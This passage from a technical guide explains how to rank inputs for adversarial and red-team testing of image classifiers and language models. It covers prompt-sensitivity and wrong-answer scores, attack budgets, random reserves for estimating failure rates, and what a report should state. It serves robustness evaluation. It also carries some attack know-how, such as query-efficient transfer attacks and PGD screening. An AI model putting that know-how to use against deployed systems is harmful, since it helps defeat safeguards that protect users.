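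On questions that require several facts, the best method's predictions were right 71% of the time. But the reported precision and recall imply that the models answered only about 11% of these prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right about 89% of the time. Razavi and colleagues did not test gradients or output probabilities.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use a gradient to limit how much a rewording can change the log-probability of the next token. If h₀ and h₁ are the model's internal states for the two wordings, then to first order

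|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

In tests of 11 small models, a higher average bound went with greater measured sensitivity within a model family. Typing errors usually moved a model's internal state more than changes in spacing and punctuation, and paraphrases moved it least.

The bound has two weaknesses as a way to rank prompts. It holds only if h₁ is close to h₀, but the distance between them grew to about 70 by the last layers of one Llama model. Computing h₁ also requires running the model on the second wording, after which a tester can compare the two outputs directly. Only the gradient norm could save computation, and Liu and Chu did not test whether it ranks individual prompts correctly.

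The template affected the logits more than the question did in nine of the 11 models. A tester who compares scores from prompts with different templates may therefore be ranking the templates rather than the questions. Putting every question into the same template before scoring avoids this.

### Predicting wrong answers

More studies have tried to predict whether an answer is wrong, rather than whether it changes. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, tested four models on trivia and on questions about common misconceptions. They took gradients with respect to the model's weights, so their results are only indirect evidence about input gradients. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B, and *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compared repeated answers with answers to paraphrases.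 *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used school maths problems and included a score for how strongly an answer depends on small local changes.

| Score | AUROC for wrong answers | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.52 and 0.55 | Grünefeld and colleagues |
| Output probabilities | 0.60 and 0.60 | Grünefeld and colleagues |
| Output probabilities | 0.58–0.63 | *The Origins of Stochasticity* |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 0.80–0.81 | *The Origins of Stochasticity* |
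| The model's own rating of its answer | 0.51 and 0.58 | *Is This Your Final Answer?* |
| Disagreement between paraphrases | 0.70 and 0.76 | *Is This Your Final Answer?* |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 0.74 and 0.75 | *Is This Your Final Answer?* |
| Local changes | 0.73–0.76 | *When the Wrong Key Wins* |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 0.78 | *When the Wrong Key Wins* |
| Local changes and repeated answers combined | 0.82 | *When the Wrong Key Wins* |

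The models and questions differ between studies, so comparisons are fairest within a single study. The gradient norm did worse than output probabilities, which need no backward pass. Grünefeld and colleagues also found that a predictor trained on three models did no better than chance on the fourth, and that the relationship between gradient norm and correctness sometimes reversed.

Asking for several answers worked better than any single-pass score but takes far more computation. Running 10,000 prompts and nine rewordings of each would require 100,000 answers, enough to test 500 prompts thoroughly if each thorough test takes 200 answers.

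Output probabilities can also do worse than chance. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's tokens were on average, had AUROCs between 0.25 and 0.59 on four tasks with Llama-2-13B-Chat. At 0.25, a tester who checked the least probable answers first would mostly check good ones. Answer length did better on three of the four tasks, with a maximum AUROC of 0.87.

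Comparing repeated answers can miss a different kind of error, because a model can make the same mistake every time. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided invented answers into those that draw on the model's knowledge of the subject and those that do not. Disagreement between five answers detected the second kind with an AUROC of about 0.84, but the first with only 0.62. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, while consistent errors stay as common or become more common. Ranking by disagreement may therefore miss a larger share of errors in larger models.

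### How one different token changes a long answer

Language models generate text one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. Two wordings of a prompt may give slightly different probabilities, but the visible text stays the same as long as they lead to the same tokens. Once a token differs, the model is continuing two different texts.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) measured how small perturbations grow in models that write out their reasoning. At first, the original and perturbed runs chose identical tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank, but it jumped when one token differed. These jumps prevented a reliable overall estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. A growth score measured before the first different token could also make a sensitive prompt look stable.

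Small differences inside a model can also grow without changing its text. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studied a small model that received a blend of tokens at each step instead of a single token. In one run, tiny differences doubled about every eight steps, while the most probable tokens kept repeating the same seven-token cycle.

Random sampling adds further differences. If two runs have a 1% chance of diverging at each token, the chance that they still match after 200 tokens is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so most long answers will differ somewhere even if the prompt stays the same. The tester should first run the original prompt several times, then check whether rewording it changes the outcome more often than rerunning it does. Comparing the final answer or action is more informative than comparing the text word for word.

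### Unstable answers and harmful ones

A prompt can be very sensitive without being dangerous, and a dangerous prompt can be completely stable. Suppose a tester tries many rewordings of three prompts:

| Request | Rewordings that change the answer | Answers that could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| A short poem about rain | 100% | 0% |
| A child's dose of medicine A | 5% | 5% |
| A child's dose of medicine B | 0% | 100% |

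Ranking the prompts by instability puts the poem first and medicine B last, the reverse of ranking them by harm. The model gives the same dangerous dose of medicine B however the prompt is worded, so testers can find the error only by checking the answer against a reliable source.

Sometimes a model's answer changes because the rewording changed the question, not because the model made a mistake. In one example from Razavi and colleagues, the original question was in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the model correctly answered Khartoum. When the question was reworded to ask for the "geographical location", the model answered "Sudan's confluence", which counted as wrong. The tester should check that the right answer is still the same before recording a failure.

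*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tests detection of incorrect answers separately from detection of inconsistent ones. Red-teamers can similarly label each answer for whether it changed and, separately, for whether it could cause harm. A sensitivity score is most useful among prompts where a wrong answer would be serious, because a change in wording could turn a safe answer into a harmful one.

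## Building the test queue and reporting what it found

No score works well on every model, so a tester has to choose one for the model at hand by first attacking a small sample of inputs. Suppose the tester has 10,100 correctly classified inputs and can afford 620 full attacks of 1,000 gradient calculations each. One way to spend the budget is:

| Step | Inputs | Cost in full attacks |
|---|---|---|
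| Strong attacks on a random pilot sample | 100 | 100 |
| The chosen score for every remaining input | 10,000 | 10 |
| Three PGD steps on the highest-ranked inputs | 2,000 | 7 |
| Full attacks on the top of the refined list | 400 | 400 |
| Full attacks on a random sample of the rest | 100 | 100 |

### Choosing a score with a pilot

The tester attacks each pilot input with several methods, at least one of them gradient-free, and computes every candidate score for that input, including output confidence.

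If about 8% of inputs are vulnerable, the pilot will contain only about eight failures. That is too few to compare scores by AUROC, since the estimate for a score with a true AUROC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.1. An attack that returns a distance, such as FAB, makes better use of a small pilot because Kendall's tau can then compare all 4,950 pairs of inputs, even if many of the distances are far from ε.

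If two scores perform about equally well, the tester should use the one that needs less computation. It also helps to list the candidate scores in advance and keep the list short, because with dozens of scores and 100 inputs, one may perform best just by chance.

### Screening in stages

The chosen score ranks all 10,000 inputs, and three PGD steps then re-rank the top 2,000. Scores that take more compute belong at this second stage, if anywhere. Inputs that fail within those three steps don't need a full attack, but the figures below don't account for the compute this saves.

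*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) shows how many queries a quick first stage can save. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attack, and the aim was to make it fail on any ten of 1,000 images with as few queries as possible. The first stage used one query per image to check whether altered images that fooled other models also fooled the target.

| Order of work | Average queries to find ten failures |
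|---|---|
| Full attack on one image after another, in random order | 24,054 |
| Single-query attempts on all images first, in random order | 101 |
| Single-query attempts first, in ranked order | 20 |

Most of the reduction in queries came from trying the quick attack on every image before attacking any in full. Ranking then reduced the remaining queries by a factor of five. The counts exclude the computation on the other models, which included a PGD attack on every image. This method therefore suits an outside tester who pays for each query but has similar models to work with.

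### Updating the queue

A tester who runs attacks in batches of perhaps 50 can use early results to reorder the rest. The simplest update is to refit, after each batch, the model that predicts failure from the score.

The tester can also stop attacking an input partway through. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) do this in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. Each time the attack restarts, they drop the images with the lowest current loss and spend the saved steps on the others. They drop a larger share at each restart, because early loss is a poor guide to which images will eventually fail. In their example, one image that did fail was only in the top 60% by loss after 100 steps, but later rose into the top 5%.

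### Weighting by occurrence and harm

Some failures matter more than others because the input is common or the mistake is harmful. Huang and colleagues estimate how common an image is by compressing it to a few numbers and measuring how densely the training images cluster around that point. They put this density and the vulnerability score on the same scale, multiply them, and test the images with the largest products. These images came from regions about 3.5 to 12 times as dense as those of randomly chosen images, while DeepGini's selections came from regions roughly half as dense or less.

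A score such as the linear distance estimate, where smaller means more vulnerable, has to be inverted before multiplying. Even then the product depends on how the tester scales the two numbers. Using the pilot to turn the score into a rough chance of failure avoids this, and the tester can then multiply by harm as well:

| Image | Chance of failure | Relative frequency | Relative harm | Product |
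|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising board | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Parking sign | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Stop sign | 0.1 | 2 | 50 | 10 |

Ranking by the chance of failure alone would put these images in the opposite order.

Weighting inputs by frequency can mislead in two situations. The first is when the collection is already a random sample of real use. Common kinds of input then appear in it more often, so multiplying by density counts their frequency twice, though an engineer who wants typical failures may accept that. The second is a deliberate attack, because an attacker can pick a rare input if it is the easiest to exploit.

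### Keeping near-duplicates out of the queue

Similar inputs tend to get similar scores, so a few groups of them can fill the top of the list. Suppose the 10,000 images are frames from 200 video clips, 50 from each. The top 400 could all come from eight clips. Density weighting makes this problem worse because near-duplicates make their own region look dense. A limit of four frames per clip would spread the 400 attacks over at least 100 clips.

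Where there are no natural groups such as clips, the tester can cluster inputs by the activations they produce in the network's last hidden layer and limit how many are tested from each cluster. The groups have to reflect similarity between the inputs themselves, not between their scores. Two of the methods that Asgari and colleagues call diversity-oriented spread the tests over different score values, so they can select near-duplicates whose scores differ and don't distinguish unrelated inputs with the same score.

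Frames that the limit excludes should stay in the pool for random testing. Otherwise the estimated failure rate will leave them out.

### Estimating the failure rate from a random reserve

Suppose 300 of the top 400 inputs fail, along with 5 of a random 100 from the other 9,600. The raw failure rate is 305 out of 500, or 61%, but it is that high because the tester chose inputs that were likely to fail. The random sample suggests that about 5% of the other 9,600 would fail, so

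estimated failure rate = (300 + 0.05 × 9,600) / 10,000 = 7.8%.

The tester attacked all of the top 400, so the sampling error comes only from the random 100. The standard error of the overall rate is 0.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or about 2.1 percentage points. With so few failures, an exact interval is better than adding and subtracting two standard errors. For 5 failures in 100, the exact 95% interval is 1.6% to 11.3%, which puts the overall rate between 4.6% and 13.8%.

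The top 400 inputs contain about 38% of the estimated 780 failures, with an interval of 22% to 66%. Inputs in the queue failed 15 times as often as the others, yet most of the failures probably lie outside it. The tester could not know this without the random sample. Even if none of the random 100 had failed, up to about 3% of the other 9,600 inputs, or nearly 300, could still be vulnerable.

This estimate is unbiased even if the score is poor, provided the tester draws the 100 inputs at random from everything outside the queue. The pilot can't serve as this sample because the tester chose the score for ranking the pilot's failures highly, so too few of those failures would fall outside the top 400.

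The split between ranked and random attacks depends on the purpose of the test. With the same failure rates, 500 attacks would give these results on average:

| Plan | Failures found | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All of the top 400, 100 of the rest | 305 | 2.1 |
| 300 of the top 400, 200 of the rest | 235 | 1.5 |
| 38 of the top 400, 462 of the rest | 52 | 1.0 |
| 500 at random from all 10,000 | 39 | 1.2 |

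The third plan, the Neyman allocation, gives the smallest error for these two groups by assigning attacks in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its results. The second plan may suit a tester who needs to find failures to fix and also needs a usable rate.

Neyman allocation requires guessing the failure rates in advance. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) base their guesses on how consistently a smaller model answers each question. They add 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation so that groups that look uniform still get tested. A yes-or-no result has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so no group gets more than about 1.7 times as many tests per question as another. Even this cautious allocation matched the precision of uniform random sampling with 22.9% fewer labels on average.

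### Sampling in proportion to the score

The tester can give every input some chance of selection and favour those with high scores, instead of attacking everything above a cut-off. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compares several such schemes for finding ordinary mistakes. One scheme, RHC sampling, randomly divides the inputs into as many groups as there are tests, then picks one input from each group with probability proportional to its score.

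The plain average over a sample that favors some inputs is biased, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes, so each result needs a weight. A failure counts as five if the input had a 20% chance of selection within its group, and as 100 if it had a 1% chance.

Those weights can make the estimate unreliable when the score misses a kind of failure, because a few failures among low-scoring inputs can then dominate it. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that a weighted estimator of this type did no better than uniform sampling on their language-model tests, even with a better measure of uncertainty.

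The duplicated-code experiments of Asgari and colleagues show the trade-off. Each method below, except random choice, used the model's confidence to select 200 inputs:

| Method | Ordinary mistakes found | Typical error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 41 | 2.5 |
| Random choice within groups of similar confidence | 42 | 1.9 |
| DeepEST | 76 | 5.6 |
| RHC sampling | 83 | 9.1 |

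*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero et al., 2021) introduced DeepEST, which uses the results so far to guide each new choice. It chooses some inputs at random and the rest by score. DeepEST found nearly as many mistakes as RHC sampling and had a smaller estimation error, but random sampling still gave a much better estimate. A ranked queue with a separate random sample is simpler than DeepEST or RHC sampling and easier for others to check.

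A good score can make the estimate from the random sample more precise. Suppose the score, converted to a chance of failure, predicts that 4% of the other 9,600 inputs will fail. For the random 100, it predicts 3.5%, but 5% fail under attack. Adding the 1.5-point difference to the 4% prediction gives an estimate of 5.5%. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines such a correction with weighted sampling and derives confidence intervals that become accurate as the sample grows. These intervals may be unreliable for a sample with only five failures.

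Leaving out the correction is riskier. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked a random 500 of 10,000 images, found the logit margin that best separated vulnerable images from robust ones, and counted how many of the full 10,000 fell on each side. The resulting estimate of robust accuracy was close to the published figure for most models, but inaccurate for the two on which the logit margin ranked images poorly, which are the models where a tester most needs the random sample.

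### When to skip ranking or abandon a score

If scoring uses C of a budget of B attacks, ranking finds more failures than random selection only if the ranked inputs fail more than B/(B − C) times as often as random ones. The score and the three PGD steps take 17 of the 620 attacks, so a failure rate 1.03 times the random rate is enough. Arnoldi singular vectors would take 485, so the ranked inputs would have to fail 4.6 times as often as random ones, which is impossible if more than 22% of random inputs fail.

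The tester can skip ranking if the pilot shows that failures are common enough, or if they can attack nearly every input. But if the model has to run on every input anyway, scoring may add almost no computation. In the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, calculating confidence and similar scores from existing outputs took a median of less than 0.02 seconds per 1,000 inputs.

After the first 100 attacks in the queue, the tester can check whether the score is working. If 8% of inputs are vulnerable, attacking 100 randomly chosen inputs would produce 14 or more failures less than 3% of the time. If the queue has produced fewer than 14, it is hard to distinguish from a random one, and the tester should try another score or switch to random order.

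The first one or two results are too few to judge a score by. On an ImageNet classifier, *Hybrid Batch Attacks* ranked 100 images by the target model's loss. The first success took an average of 32,490 queries in ranked order, compared with 22,178 in random order. Reaching the tenth success took 257,594 queries in ranked order, compared with 421,365 in random order.

The tester can also use the ranks of the failures in the random reserve to decide whether to extend the queue. If all five rank between 401 and 1,000, the tester should extend it. If some rank near the bottom, the score is missing a kind of failure, perhaps because of gradient masking, and a longer queue will not help. The tester also needs a new pilot whenever the model is retrained.

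### Why a failed attack is not proof of safety

In the worked case, 195 of the 500 inputs survived, but a stronger attack might still succeed on some of them. Liu, Cheng and colleagues tested their method on nearly 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than earlier attacks had on every one, with about a tenth as many steps on average. Some images that had survived the earlier attacks were therefore vulnerable.

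Missed failures in the random reserve affect the estimate most. If a stronger attack succeeds on two more of those 100 inputs, the estimated failure rate rises from 7.8% to 9.7%, because each reserve input represents 96 inputs. Two more failures in the top 400 would add only 0.02 points. A tester with spare computation should use a different method to attack the 95 reserve inputs that have not yet failed.

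The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for failures the attack missed, so the true failure rate could be above 13.8%.

### What the report must state

Readers need enough detail to repeat the test and to separate the success of the ranking from the weakness of the model. For the worked case, the report could include:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and inputs | Model version, source of the 10,100 inputs, and number removed because the model already got them wrong |
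| Definition of failure | Any change of label within ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm |
| Scores | Every score tried, its tau on the pilot, and the reason for the final choice |
| Order of testing | Linear distance estimate, then the logit gap after three PGD steps, with at most four frames per clip |
| Attacks | Types, steps, restarts and software versions |
| Total cost | 617 full attacks, including the pilot and scoring |
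| Ranked inputs | 300 failures in 400, and the number of clips they came from |
| Random reserve | 5 failures in 100, drawn from the other 9,600 |
| Estimated failure rate | 7.8%, with a 95% interval of 4.6% to 13.8% |
| Survivors | 195 inputs with no failure found, not described as safe |

If the tester weighted the queue by frequency or harm, the report should state the weights and who chose them. It should also include the results for any score the tester abandoned partway through, since leaving them out would make the ranking look more reliable than it was.

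A file with each input's score, rank, selection method and attack result would let others recalculate these figures. They could also test a different score on the random reserve without running new attacks. The 305 successful perturbations belong in the file too, because anyone with access to the model can confirm each one with a single forward pass.
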